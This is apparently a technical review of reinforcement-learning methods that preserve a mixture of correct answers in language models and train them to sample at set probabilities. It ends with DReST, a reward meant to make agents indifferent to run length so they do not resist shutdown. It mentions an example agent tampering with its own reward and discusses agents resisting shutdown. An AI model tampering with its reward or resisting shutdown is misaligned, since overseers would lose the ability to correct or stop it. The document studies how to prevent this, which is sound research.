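Suppose A and B both originally earn 1, the reference model favours A by 9 to 1, and β is 0.1. A still earns 1, but B now earns 1 + 0.1 × log 9, or about 1.22. The extra 0.22 multiplies B's weight in the target distribution by nine, which makes the two answers equally likely. At β = 0.001, a bonus of 0.0022 has the same effect. Good answers with different original rewards also end up equally likely, because r(z) replaces those rewards.

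The bonus can't maintain the mixture by itself. Without the KL penalty, B would simply be the better-paid answer, and the policy would learn to give it every time. Subtracting the penalty, β log( π(y)/ref(y) ), leaves each good answer with

r(z) + β log ref(z) − β log π(y)

Only the last term differs between good answers, and it is the same term an entropy bonus adds. MARA therefore works like an entropy bonus that applies only to good answers. If the policy drifts to a 70/30 split between two good answers, the rarer one earns 0.085 more than the common one at β = 0.1, but only 0.00085 more at β = 0.001.

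This balance requires the bonus and the penalty to stay on the same scale. GRPO often adds the KL penalty separately and divides only the rewards by their standard deviation. In a group of eight correct answers, seven As and one B, that division gives B an advantage of 2.65 whether its bonus was 0.22 or 0.0022. For their chat experiments, GX-Chen and colleagues combined MARA with RLOO, which compares each answer with the average of the others and doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

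Like an entropy bonus, MARA gives equal probability to texts rather than to outcomes, so an answer with more acceptable wordings gets a larger share. If two correct 1,000-token texts have average log-probabilities of −0.3 and −0.6 per token under the reference model, the second gets 0.3 more reward at β = 0.001 because it is less natural.

MARA did well when a model had to pick 1 or 2, but that experiment involves only short texts. Its other results are more modest. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat requests and counted the top-scoring answers in each batch as good. A reward model not used in training gave MARA's answers 1.45, or 1.60 with a forward KL penalty, compared with 1.32 for GRPO's. The two versions of MARA averaged 4.14 and 4.62 distinct answers and GRPO averaged 3.96, with standard errors of about 0.25. Variety in meaning was no higher than with GRPO and lower than in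 the base model. On one drug-design task, MARA found 4% more high-scoring molecules than the standard method, with no clear gain in structural variety.

### Dividing the reward by frequency

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes inverse probability scaling, which divides each outcome's reward by that outcome's current probability. A reward of 1 becomes 1.25 for an outcome with a probability of 80% and 5 for one with a probability of 20%.

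Taken literally, this objective rewards nothing. Its expected value is

Σ p(i) · r(i)/p(i) = Σ r(i)

which is the same for every policy, so its gradient is zero. The method gets round this with a stopped gradient, meaning that the algorithm treats the p in the denominator as a fixed number when it computes the update. The logits then change at the rate

dz(i)/dt = r(i) − p(i) Σ r(k)

and stop changing when each outcome's probability is its share of the total reward. Rewards of 1, 1 and 0.5 lead to probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%.

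This update is also the exact gradient of a different objective, Σ r(i) log p(i). Maximizing this objective is the same as minimizing the forward KL divergence from the reward-proportional distribution to the policy. The objective has only one best policy, and with exact probabilities the logits move towards it from any starting point. When the policy is split 70/30 between two answers that each earn a reward of 1, the common answer's logit falls at a rate of 0.4 and the rare one's rises at the same rate. Under plain gradients, this update closes the gap about 22 times as fast as MARA does at β = 0.1.

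The drawback is that worse outcomes keep their share however long training lasts. In the three-outcome example, the average reward stays at 0.9, although the policy could earn 1. The loss grows when there are many poor outcomes. If one answer earns 1 and a thousand others earn 0.01 each, the best answer gets only 9% of the probability. The target also depends on where the reward scale starts, since adding 1 to every reward would change 40/40/20 to about 36/36/27. None of this matters when a program scores every wrong answer as exactly zero and gives every right answer the same reward, because the target is then an even split among the right answers.

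The method estimates each outcome's probability from its frequency in a GRPO group. Suppose a group of eight correct answers contains six As and two Bs. Each A has a scaled reward of 1.33 and each B has 4. The mean is 2, so the advantage is −0.58 for each A and +1.73 for each B, and training makes A less likely even though it is correct. But if all eight answers are A, their scaled rewards are equal and there is no update. When the model answers A 99% of the time and B 1%, about 92% of groups are all A.

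The paper tested the method on grids with several equally good regions. On a two-dimensional grid with four such regions, the distance between the policy's distribution and the target fell from 0.028 with GRPO to 0.003 with the method, a reduction of 89%. On a four-dimensional grid with 16 regions, it fell from 0.00052 to 0.00037, or 29%. The second reduction was probably smaller because a group rarely contains the same endpoint twice when there are many endpoints. Every endpoint in the group then has the same estimated frequency, so the scaling multiplies all the rewards by the same number, which GRPO's normalization cancels.

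The gains were much larger on HypoSpace, a set of reasoning puzzles that each have a known, finite set of valid answers. The share of those answers that the trained model produced rose from 16% to 44% on puzzles about cause and effect, from 32% to 90% on reconstructing three-dimensional shapes, and from about 10% to 61% on logical rules. This is some of the best evidence that changing the reward can preserve different correct outcomes, but the share doesn't measure how evenly the model chooses among valid answers. The results also varied erratically with group size. In one setting, groups of 16 produced the 44% on cause and effect, while groups of 32 produced 26%.

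The method also found 1,478 good molecules on a drug-design task where the standard method found one. This comparison may overstate the improvement, because the standard method performed better elsewhere. It failed to find 100 good molecules within 5,000 evaluations here, but it needed only about 1,400 in GX-Chen and colleagues' runs on a task with the same name.

### Flow networks

Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues introduced generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, in 2021 to sample outcomes in proportion to reward. The method treats probability as a fluid that enters at a starting state, passes through partly built objects and collects at the finished ones. Training adjusts the flows until the amount reaching each finished object is proportional to its reward.

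For text written from left to right, one way to train such a network is to minimize

( log Z + log π(y) − log R(y) )²

for each sampled text y, where R(y) is a positive reward and Z is the total reward over all texts. This "trajectory balance" loss is zero for every text only if π(y) = R(y)/Z.

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, adapted the loss to language models by setting R(y) to ref(y) · exp( s·r(y) ), with s = 15. A policy with zero loss then satisfies

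π(y) ∝ ref(y) · exp( s·r(y) )

This is exactly the target distribution of an ordinary KL penalty with β = 1/s, or about 0.067. Two equally good answers keep the odds they had under the reference model, such as 9 to 1. FlowRL pulls towards those odds much more strongly than a KL penalty with β = 0.001 does, and it continues to do so when every answer in a group is right.

Zhu and colleagues trained a modified version that divides each log-probability by the length of the answer, to keep long answers from destabilizing training. This division makes the target depend on length. If the target makes a correct 1,000-token answer ten times as likely as it is under the reference model, it makes an equally rewarded 2,000-token answer 100 times as likely.

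FlowRL raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on six maths benchmarks to 35.6%, compared with 32.5% for GRPO. When GPT-4o-mini judged the variety of the solutions, FlowRL scored nearly twice as high as the best of the other methods.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GFlowRL*, questioned how FlowRL achieves this. FlowRL trains a small extra network to estimate log Z for each prompt. When they replaced the network's output with random numbers, accuracy was 36.2%, slightly higher than with the learned estimates. Training with the learned estimates was also unstable, with enormous gradients in 55 of 421 steps.

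In the basic loss, log Z is the same for every answer to a prompt, so its effect on the update averages out to zero, like that of a baseline in ordinary policy-gradient training. The result with random numbers therefore shows that FlowRL doesn't need a learned log Z, but its target may still have an effect. In a separate test with a three-peaked target, however, both versions produced nearly uniform samples and missed the peaks.

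Liu and colleagues' own method, GFlowRL, estimates log Z by averaging over the answers that training has already sampled. It reached 40.9% on the maths benchmarks. Another language model rated the variety of its answers at 3.9 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.6 for FlowRL and 1.2 for GRPO. Training was also stable with a 235-billion-parameter model, although they reported only accuracy at that size. They note that their theorem describes the policy at which the loss would be zero and doesn't guarantee that training reaches it.

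A judge's rating of variety is also weaker evidence than a count of outcomes. On the HypoSpace puzzles about cause and effect, FlowRL found 13% of the valid answers and GRPO found 16%. On the two-dimensional grid, FlowRL collapsed much as GRPO did.

### The base model without its mistakes

Another possible target is the filtered model, the base model with its wrong answers removed. Training can't aim at it directly with reverse KL because, as Dymetman points out, the divergence is infinite for any policy that gives a wrong answer some probability, and every softmax policy does. Forward KL avoids this because it averages only over the target's answers.

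Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, use a family of divergences that runs from forward KL at α = 0 to reverse KL at α = 1. If G(y) is the filtered model's probability for an answer, that answer's reward is

( G(y)/π(y) )^(1 − α) − 1

up to a maximum that keeps rare answers from producing huge updates. Computing G(y) requires an estimate of how often the base model solves the problem. A wrong answer always earns −1, since its G(y) is zero.

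The table shows the rewards when the filtered model is split 70/30 between two right answers and the policy has drifted to 90/10.

| α | Reward for the common answer | Reward for the rare answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | +2.00 |
| 0.5 | −0.12 | +0.73 |
| 0.9 | −0.02 | +0.12 |
| 0.999 | −0.0003 | +0.001 |

Near α = 1, every correct answer earns about 0 and every wrong one earns −1, so the method becomes ordinary training for correctness. Lower values of α restore the 70/30 split more strongly but penalize mistakes relatively less.

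Kruszewski and colleagues tested the method on proving theorems in Lean, a programming language that checks proofs automatically. High values of α gave the best accuracy on single attempts. With low values, the model proved the most theorems within 256 attempts, more than with any earlier method they compared. This is good evidence that α controls a trade-off between reliability and coverage. The results don't show whether the model kept several proofs of the same theorem in their original proportions.

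*The Choice of Divergence* also uses divergences from this wider family, but to replace the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model, not to change how training approaches a target.

DMPO, the method in which Li and colleagues match shares within each group of sampled answers, adds

λ · average of ( p(i) − q(i) )²

to the GRPO loss, where p(i) is an answer's target share and q(i) is its share under the policy, based on its average log-probability per token. For a choice between two single tokens, this does pull the policy back towards an even split. In a group with six As and two Bs, all correct, each answer's target share is 12.5%. A policy at 70/30 gives each A a share of 14.6% and each B 6.3%, so the loss favours B. With long answers, averaging over tokens hides most of the difference, as the earlier example of two 1,000-token answers showed. Besides the gain on text-based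 optimization problems, Li and colleagues report a relative gain of 12% in solution quality on visual ones, and smaller gains of about 2% on maths and other tasks.

### Scoring several answers together

Instead of scoring answers one at a time, developers can reward a set of them. Li and colleagues cite work by Chen and others that uses pass@k itself as the training reward. For a single problem that the policy answers correctly with probability p, the expected reward is

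1 − (1 − p)^k

This formula depends only on the total probability of being right, so training for pass@k doesn't reward variety among answers that are certain to be right.

Pass@k with k > 1 does reward hedging when the policy is unsure. For example, a policy might face two kinds of problem it can't tell apart, where method A solves 60% of the problems and method B solves the other 40%. Always using A gives the best pass@1, 60%. The best pass@2 is 76%, which comes from using A 60% of the time and B 40%. For pass@10, the best split is about 51/49. Drifting from the best split lowers the expected score, so training tends to correct the drift. The incentive to hedge disappears if the policy learns to tell the two kinds of problem apart.

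To reward variety among right answers, the score has to count them separately. If there are two right answers and the reward is the number of different ones in a set of k, a policy that gives them probabilities p and 1 − p earns on average

2 − p^k − (1 − p)^k

For sets of two, the expected reward is 1.50 at 50/50, 1.42 at 70/30 and 1 after complete collapse. For sets of 16, it is already 1.997 out of a possible 2 at 70/30. Large sets therefore protect against losing an answer altogether but do very little to correct smaller drifts.

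### Training each strategy separately

Huang and colleagues' Mesh Learning assigns strategies to the policy during training instead of letting it choose them. Before training, a separate language model writes several short descriptions of different ways to approach each problem. The policy then makes a separate group of attempts at the problem for each description. Strategy-balancing regularization also compares progress across the strategies and keeps any one of them from improving much faster than the rest.

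Accuracy improved by up to 13.4 percentage points for Qwen models and 11.5 for Phi models. The researchers also prove that, under certain conditions, training settles at a point where every strategy has a nonzero probability. This guarantee is weak, because a probability of one in a million would satisfy it.

The method is also better suited to keeping strategies available than to making the policy choose among them at random. During training, the descriptions come from outside and the loss excludes their tokens, so the policy gets no direct training in how often to propose each strategy. At test time it has to propose one itself, and it could propose the same one every time even if it is good at all of them.

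### Changing the advantage

In *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, Alex Turner and Michael Einhorn (2023) tried to prevent collapse by limiting how much a policy can learn from one kind of reward. In their example, a model continues the phrase "We had a" with either "wedding", for a reward of 1, or "party", for a reward of 0.5. The two words start out equally likely, and the algorithm uses the last reward as its estimate of the average reward.

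After the first "wedding", the advantage is 1 and the word's probability rises to 73%. The next word, "party", earns 0.5 less than the new estimate, which raises the probability of "wedding" to 82%. A second "party" matches the estimate and changes nothing, but the next "wedding" earns 0.5 more than the estimate, and its probability reaches 88%. These updates can continue forever, even though the model learned early on what both words earn.

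Their alternative, action-conditioned TD error (ACTDE), compares each reward with an estimate for that particular action. The first "wedding" still adds 1 to its logit and the first "party" adds 0.5. After that, both estimates are correct and the updates stop. The policy ends up at

π(a) ∝ π₀(a) · exp( r(a) )

where π₀ is the starting policy. With an even start, this is a softmax over the rewards, which gives "wedding" about 62%. The target is the same as that of a KL penalty with β = 1 and the starting policy as the reference.

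If other training pushes the policy from 62/38 to 90/10, a KL penalty would push it back, but under ACTDE the reward estimates are still correct, so the updates remain zero. The final mixture also depends on how quickly the estimates are updated. If each one moves only halfway towards a new reward, the total change to each logit doubles, and "wedding" ends at 73%.

Even when the method works as intended, the result can be nearly deterministic. Turner and Einhorn describe an agent that earns 10 for eating pizza and 100 for tampering with its own reward. It starts out tampering 99% of the time. They put the final probability of eating pizza at 0.02%, but their formula gives odds of about 10⁴¹ to 1 against it.

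Einhorn tested ACTDE on a small transformer that played the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. The payoffs made it best to alternate between cooperating and defecting. PPO learned this almost at once. With ACTDE, the model usually alternated at first, then slowly drifted towards more even probabilities over 10,000 rounds of training. Results varied between trials and with implementation details. The model didn't collapse, but didn't clearly settle on the mixture the theory predicts either. Turner and Einhorn thought it was probably heading towards a uniform policy.

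Commenters on the post disputed the diagnosis. One argued that the true advantage doesn't oscillate and that the problem in the example comes from estimating it with a fixed learning rate. Turner replied that ACTDE converges even with a fixed rate. The commenter is right that the oscillation isn't needed for collapse. With a perfect estimate of the average reward, "wedding" still has a positive advantage as long as the policy sometimes outputs "party", so its probability keeps rising.

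Others objected to the goal itself. If one action saves a life and the other is murder, a policy should never choose murder, but a softmax over rewards always gives it some probability. Turner answered that he sees reward as a way to shape how a model makes decisions rather than as a statement of which action is best. That answer doesn't remove the risk when the policy still sometimes takes a dangerous action. Another commenter pointed out that entropy and KL penalties already have a well-understood optimum.

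### Which methods restore a disturbed mixture?

The table compares the methods on two fully correct answers, A and B, which are equally long and can each be worded in only one way. The reference model gives A nine times the probability of B, and ACTDE starts from that model.

| Method | Intended split | Pull back after a disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| MARA | even | yes, but weak when β is small |
| Inverse probability scaling | even | strong if both answers appear in the group |
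| FlowRL and GFlowRL | 9 to 1 | yes |
| α-divergence to the filtered model | 9 to 1 | yes, but weak when α is near 1 |
| DMPO | even | yes for short answers, very weak for long ones |
| Pass@k | none | none |
| Counting different right answers | even | yes, but weak for large sets |
| Mesh Learning | not specified | only between strategies, during training |
| ACTDE | 9 to 1 | none once the estimates are correct |

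A developer who wants a 70/30 split could adapt several of these methods. Inverse probability scaling needs rewards of 0.7 and 0.3, although estimating frequencies from groups of eight would shift the balance point to about 71/29. With MARA, replacing the bonus for B with 0.135 at β = 0.1 would change the reference model's 9-to-1 ratio to 7 to 3. FlowRL and the α-divergence method need a reference model that already has the right split. DReST, the reward scheme for agents that choose between short and long runs, also gives less reward for choices the agent has made often.

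Any incentive that works through sampled rewards weakens once an answer becomes very rare. If B's probability has fallen to 0.01%, only about one group of eight in 1,250 contains it, and the other groups contain no B to reinforce. When a single token determines the answer, developers can avoid this problem by computing a KL penalty from the full next-token distribution. The penalty then raises B's probability at every update, even if the model never samples it.

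## Can a language model be trained to pick outcomes with chosen probabilities?

Fine-tuning can teach a language model to pick outcomes with probabilities close to the chosen ones, at least when the options are short and the developer can write down the target probabilities. The skill carries over only partly to kinds of distribution that the training didn't include. Without such training, models are poor at choosing at random, even when they can describe the right distribution.

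### Stating the odds without following them

In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) gave models a text in which someone draws a marble, without looking, from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles. They then measured the probability the models assigned to each colour. GPT-4o gave red 99.7%, when the correct probability was 50.2%. On problems with two options, all 12 chat models did worse than a crude rule that always gives 70% to the option with the larger number. On the marble problems, the rule's average error was half that of the best model.

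*Flipping Against All Odds* (Xiao, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) asked language models for coin flips at 101 probabilities, repeating each request 100 times. The share of heads from Llama-3.1-70B missed the requested probability by about 20 percentage points on average. A perfect coin would miss by about 3 points, since 100 flips rarely match their probability exactly. Yet the same model could usually tell whether a set of flips from a computer program fitted a stated probability. Llama's error halved when the prompt gave the probabilities of both heads and tails instead of heads alone, but the best wording differed between models. Longer reasoning didn't reliably reduce the error.

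A model that does tolerably well on a fair coin may still fail on a biased one. Misaki and Akiba (2025) tested GPT-4o in *String Seed of Thought*, and it split fair flips roughly two to one. When they asked for heads 30% of the time and tails 70%, its score was exactly what a model would get by answering tails on all 1,000 flips.

Newer models have the same problem. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) tested 11 leading models on 15 distributions. With a separate request for each number, 10 of the 11 failed the statistical test on every distribution. When the models wrote many numbers in one response, so that each choice could depend on the earlier ones, the median pass rate was still only 7%. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) found similar failures in Gemini and Qwen3 models, which also favoured different options when the prompt listed them in a different order.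 A failed test shows that a model's choices don't match the target, but not by how much. No published test appears to cover the leading models of late 2026.

### Why a log score rewards the true probabilities

The standard way to train for a target distribution rests on an idea from forecasting. Suppose a forecaster states probabilities p(x) for outcomes whose true probabilities are q(x). A scoring rule is called proper if stating the true probabilities gives the highest expected score. The log score, which pays log p(x) when x happens, is proper. The expected score from stating q, minus the expected score from stating p, is

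Σ q(x) log q(x) − Σ q(x) log p(x) = KL(q‖p)

To prove that this is never negative, use the fact that log t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. Setting t = p(x)/q(x) and summing over the outcomes that can happen gives

−KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log( p(x)/q(x) ) ≤ Σ ( p(x) − q(x) ) ≤ 0

Equality requires p(x) = q(x) for every outcome, so no other forecast does as well.

If the true split is 70/30, a forecast of 70/30 has an expected score of −0.61, compared with −0.63 for 60/40, −0.76 for 90/10 and −1.39 for 99/1.

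In fine-tuning, the training examples come from the target distribution and the model's own probabilities serve as the forecast. With one logit per outcome, the average update matches that of inverse probability scaling with exact probabilities and rewards equal to the target probabilities q(x). If a policy has drifted from a 70/30 target to 90/10, this update pushes it back to 70/30.

The result depends on whether the policy itself draws the outcome. If it does, and it receives log q(x) as an ordinary reward with q(A) = 0.7 and q(B) = 0.3, the reward is −0.36 for A and −1.20 for B, so the best policy always picks A. A proper score can also train a model to state accurate probabilities without training it to pick outcomes with those probabilities. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes a method in which a model writes an answer and its confidence, and the reward depends on both correctness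 and calibration. A model could get a perfect calibration score by saying "70%" and giving the same answer every time.

### Fine-tuning on a target distribution

Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models*, used the log score to train three chat models to pick a number from one to ten. Before training, two of the models picked five more than 60% of the time, and the entropy of the three models' choices ranged from 1.07 to 1.88 nats. After at most 50 training steps, it ranged from 2.28 to 2.30 nats, close to the 2.30 of an even split. The researchers also trained the models on 200 first names drawn from US birth records. Before this training, the models produced between 129 and 225 different names in 1,000 attempts. Afterward they produced between 442 and 490, and most of the output was names outside the training sample.

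Some of this carried over to other tasks. Zhang and colleagues trained on five of six kinds of request, such as fruits, dates and occupations, and tested on the sixth. Entropy rose on the unseen kind in all three models. But the added variety didn't always bring the right proportions. When a Llama model trained on all six tasks wrote 1,000 invented biographies, the name Evelyn appeared 11 times, down from 284 before the training, but 76% of the subjects were still women, down from 97%. The researchers got the split close to even only by training on biographical details with a balanced mix of genders.

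In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) trained models on a much wider range of material, with more than 90 tasks built from survey answers, individual preferences, random draws and other data. Each training example describes a task and then lists many outputs in random order, and the model learns to predict only the outputs. The team tested three models on seven sets of unseen tasks, including draws from an urn with known contents. Models trained this way came closer to the target than the base models in 10 of 21 comparisons, tied in 10 and did worse in one. The ordinary chat versions were further from the target than the base models in 20 of the 21, consistent with the loss of variety in preference training.

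These comparisons count only the probability on valid answers, rescaled to sum to 1. This favors the base models, which put only about half of their probability on valid answers, while the trained models put over 90% there. Sorensen and colleagues found that their models had about the same general ability as the base models and generally less than the chat versions.

In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) asked how far the skill extends to unfamiliar kinds of distribution. They trained 12 models, with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, on 24 families of mathematical distributions and tested them on 12 other families, including biased coins and a choice among six outcomes with stated probabilities.

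One version of Baldelli and colleagues' method computes the correct probability of every next token. Suppose the target is 12 with probability 20%, 15 with 30% and 30 with 50%, and each digit is a token. The first digit should be 1 or 3 with equal probability, and after a 1 the next digit should be 2 with probability 40% and 5 with 60%. The second version trains on answers drawn from the target. The second version took about ten times as many updates, but the two performed about equally well with the same number of updates. Both cut the error on unseen families and unseen settings by a median factor of two to four.

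The training also changed how models answered everyday requests for something random, such as a city or an animal. The share of distinct answers from Qwen3-14B rose from 11% to 49%. The share rose in 8 of the 12 models but fell in the smallest Qwen model and in both Llama models. Many models got worse at arithmetic, perhaps because the training taught them to answer without reasoning first.

### Reinforcement learning towards a target

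Reinforcement learning normally scores one answer at a time, but a single "heads" can't be right or wrong. Scoring a whole group of answers by how well it matches the target doesn't work directly with GRPO either, because every answer in the group then gets the same score, and GRPO makes no update when the scores are equal.

Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, give each answer its own reward instead:

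reward = 2 ( q(x) − share of the other answers that are x )

Suppose the target is 70% A and 30% B, and a group of eight answers contains seven As and one B. Each A has six As among the other seven answers, so its reward is 2 × (0.70 − 0.86) = −0.31. None of the other answers is B, so the B's reward is 2 × (0.30 − 0) = 0.60. After GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, each A has an advantage of −0.11 and the B has an advantage of +0.80.

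Before that subtraction, the average update follows the gradient that reduces Σ( π(x) − q(x) )², the squared distance between the policy and the target. This distance is also the expected loss under another proper scoring rule, the quadratic score. Subtracting the mean shifts the policy slightly towards the more common answers. According to the formula in Arabi and colleagues' proof, a model trained towards a 70/30 split ends up at about 70.3/29.7 with groups of 64 answers and 73/27 with groups of eight. Like inverse probability scaling, the method also has the weakness that a group of identical answers produces no update.

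Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct gave heads a probability of 68% for a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time. About an hour of training on one graphics processor lowered this to 4%, which is still eight times the target.

The next table shows the median error on broader tests. The error is the share of probability in the wrong place, minus the share that a perfect sampler would misplace by chance. The first two rows leave out one family of distributions with many rare outcomes.

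| Test distributions | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 0.477 | 0.101 | 79% |
| Same families, new parameters | 0.483 | 0.161 | 67% |
| New families | 0.589 | 0.376 | 36% |

An error of 0.376 is large, so a model that has learned to flip biased coins can't be relied on to sample accurately from an unfamiliar distribution. Larger untrained models did no better than the small one on the new families of distributions. Training transferred better between practical tasks with at most six options. Training on urn draws and national opinion surveys reduced the error on an unseen task about book preferences by 61% to 72%.

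Supervised training with the log score did better on new parameters (an error of 0.094) and slightly worse on new families (0.406). It also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 58% to 48%, while reinforcement learning left it unchanged. Such a drop isn't inevitable, since Zhang and colleagues saw no substantial change in general ability after their much shorter training. Reinforcement learning on the practical tasks did lower the MMLU score, by two points.

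The size of the reward matters for rare outcomes. Arabi and colleagues also tried rewarding only the direction of the error, with +1 if an outcome was too rare and −1 if it was too common. In a group of 64 samples, an outcome with a target of 0.1% or 0.5% looks too common if it appears even once and too rare if it doesn't. The balance point is therefore about 1.1% for both targets.

*MaD-RL* (2026) combines a target distribution with an ordinary task reward, in experiments on maths in several human languages and coding in several programming languages. This is close to training a model to give two kinds of correct answer in a 70/30 ratio. Models matched uneven targets more closely when trained with objectives based on KL divergence and a related measure than with one based on squared distance. A plausible reason is that squared distance barely penalizes errors on rare outcomes. If an outcome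 should have a probability of 1% and has 0.1%, the squared difference is less than 0.0001.

A language model's architecture probably doesn't prevent it from choosing between two outcomes with set probabilities. In *Distribution Prompting*, Wang, Zhu and Shi (2025) searched for prompts that would make a model produce given next-token distributions, and found moderate-entropy distributions the hardest to produce. A 70/30 choice has an entropy of only 0.61 nats, compared with nearly 11 for an even spread over 50,000 tokens, so it is probably one of the easier, low-entropy targets.

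### Where the randomness comes from

The network computes the same next-token probabilities whenever it receives the same text, so something else has to supply the randomness. Developers have three main options.

The methods above train the probabilities of the answer itself. The software that runs the model then uses a random number generator to select a single token. This one draw determines the outcome, so any error in the token probabilities directly affects how often each outcome occurs.

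Misaki and Akiba's method, String Seed of Thought, prompts a model to write a random string and then compute its choice from that string. To choose A with 70% probability and B with 30%, the model could add up the string's character codes and pick A if the last digit of the sum is 0 to 6. The randomness still comes from the sampler, but the choice depends on many sampled tokens.

Combining draws can cancel a bias. Suppose a model writes only 0s and 1s, each digit is a 1 with probability 70%, and the digits are independent. The probability that the string contains an even number of 1s differs from 50% by

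½ × 0.4ⁿ

where n is the number of digits. That is 20 percentage points for one digit and 0.005 for ten. The digits that models write aren't really independent, but Misaki and Akiba prove a similar bound for correlated characters, provided the model combines them with a suitable hash function.

With this prompt, DeepSeek-R1's choices on the 30/70 coin were about as close to the target as those of a true random number generator. In rock-paper-scissors, it roughly broke even against ten programs designed to exploit patterns. The method requires correct arithmetic, which models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters often can't do. A model may also use only the first character, which brings back the bias. Baldelli and colleagues found that the prompt was less accurate than fine-tuning for the models they tested.

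A program can put a fresh random number, or seed, in each prompt, with a rule such as "choose A if the number is 70 or below". Misaki and Akiba found that a fresh random string from outside the model also improved its choices, though less than a string the model wrote itself when the target probabilities were uneven. They suggest that models write strings that are easier for them to use. An outside seed also simplifies training, because each seed has one correct answer and a program can check it. The variety in the model's choices then comes from the different seeds in the prompts.

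In verbalized rejection sampling, which Xiao and colleagues propose, a program flips a fair coin and the model decides whether to keep the result. If the model rejects it, the program flips again. For a target of 30% heads, the model should keep every tails and 43% of heads. If it keeps 53% of heads instead, the final share of heads is 35%. The same ten-point error would give 40% if the model picked heads or tails directly.

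This cut Llama's average error from 20 points to 6. When the researchers removed the outside coin by always proposing heads, the model's decisions to keep heads were off by about 12 points. So the prompt's wording explains part of the improvement, and the outside coin and the procedure explain the rest.

### What decoding temperature does

The mixture that users see also depends on the softmax temperature T. Changing it from 1 to T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, before rescaling. For a 60/40 choice at T = 0.5, the more likely token gets

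0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.36 / 0.52 = 69%

The table shows what happens to a 60/40 choice under each source of randomness, assuming the model has the right probabilities at T = 1 and follows the rule without mistakes.

| Source of randomness | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single token | 60/40 | 69/31 | 100/0 |
| String the model writes | 60/40 | about 60/40 if the string stays varied | same outcome every time |
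| Rejection sampling with an outside coin | 60/40 | 56/44 | 50/50 |
| Outside seed and a fixed rule | 60/40 | 60/40 | 60/40 |

A choice based on a string the model writes itself can stay close to its intended probabilities after a moderate change in temperature. In the example with ten binary digits, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the probability of a 1 from 70% to 84%, but the probability of each final choice is still within 1.2 percentage points of 50%. At temperature zero, the same prompt produces the same string, apart from the effects of small numerical differences between runs. Misaki and Akiba got complex strings at temperature zero, but the model wrote 100 of them in sequence, so their result doesn't show that separate runs would give different strings.

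The entries for rejection sampling assume that a single token determines whether the model keeps a fair coin flip. For a 60/40 target, the model should keep two thirds of the flips that land on the less likely side. At temperature zero it keeps all of them, so the result is 50/50. For a 70/30 target it should keep only 43% of them, so at temperature zero it keeps none and the result is 100/0.

Changing the temperature can reverse which outcome is more common. Suppose answer A has one possible first token, with a probability of 40%, while answer B has three, with 20% each. At T = 1, B is more likely, by 60% to 40%. At T = 0.5, A is more likely, at 57%, and at T = 0 the model always answers A.

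Changing the temperature is also a poor substitute for training. Arabi and colleagues' model gave heads a 68% probability when the target was 0.5%, and no positive temperature can bring that below 50%. Even when they used the right answer to choose the best temperature for each target, the error on new families fell by only 19%.

Developers who know the temperature in advance can adjust the training target to match, for example by training the policy to about 55/45 at T = 1 to get 60/40 at T = 0.5. But if users can change the temperature, or if the model runs at temperature zero, only the outside seed keeps the intended split.

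## What happened when agents were trained to choose at random between short and long runs?

The agents learned to choose at random, and they mostly kept doing so on tasks they hadn't seen. Some were small neural networks that moved around grids, and others were language models with 8 to 20 billion parameters. After training, the language models' choice between two run lengths had a measured entropy of 0.65 to 0.88 bits, compared with less than 0.06 bits for the same models trained on an ordinary reward. The training was meant to produce agents that don't resist being shut down, but the evidence that it achieves this is weaker.

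### Why randomize over run length?

An agent that can earn more reward by running longer has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher at MIT, proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) define preference purely by behaviour in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. The trained agent should therefore pick a run length at random and then do as well as it can in the time it has.

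An agent that chooses at random between short and long runs could still consistently allow itself to be shut down, rather than choosing at random whether to resist. Outside a simple test, an agent can rarely fix its run length exactly. Resisting might lower the chance of an early shutdown from 99% to 1%, but both early and late shutdown would remain possible. Thornley and colleagues argue that a competent agent won't use resources to change the odds between outcomes when it has no preference between them, just as someone content to settle a question with a coin flip has no reason to pay for a biased coin. Resisting shutdown nearly always uses some time, energy or computing power, so the agent wouldn't resist.

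They prove this conclusion from conditions they expect capable agents to meet. The step illustrated by the coin is the most doubtful because it connects two different kinds of choice. That step is reasonable for an agent whose choices are consistent with each other. But training could teach a model to randomize when it can pick a run length freely, and not change what it does when it has to give something up to influence the length.

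An agent that chooses the long run 70% of the time still lacks a preference by this definition, so some drift from an even split would be acceptable as long as the agent chose both lengths reasonably often.

### The reward

The reward is called DReST, short for "discounted reward for same-length trajectories". The agent plays the same task several times, and a run length earns less the more often the agent has already chosen it. In round i, the reward for collecting a coin of value c is

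λ^(a − (i−1)/k) · c/m

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, a is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same run length as in the current round, and k is the number of lengths available. The divisor m is the highest total coin value the agent could collect in a run of the chosen length. Dividing by m makes the best short run and the best long run equally valuable before the discount.

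The term (i−1)/k is the number of times each length would have come up so far if the agent had used them all equally. The agent earns less than the normal reward for a length it has used more often than this, and more for a length it has used less often.

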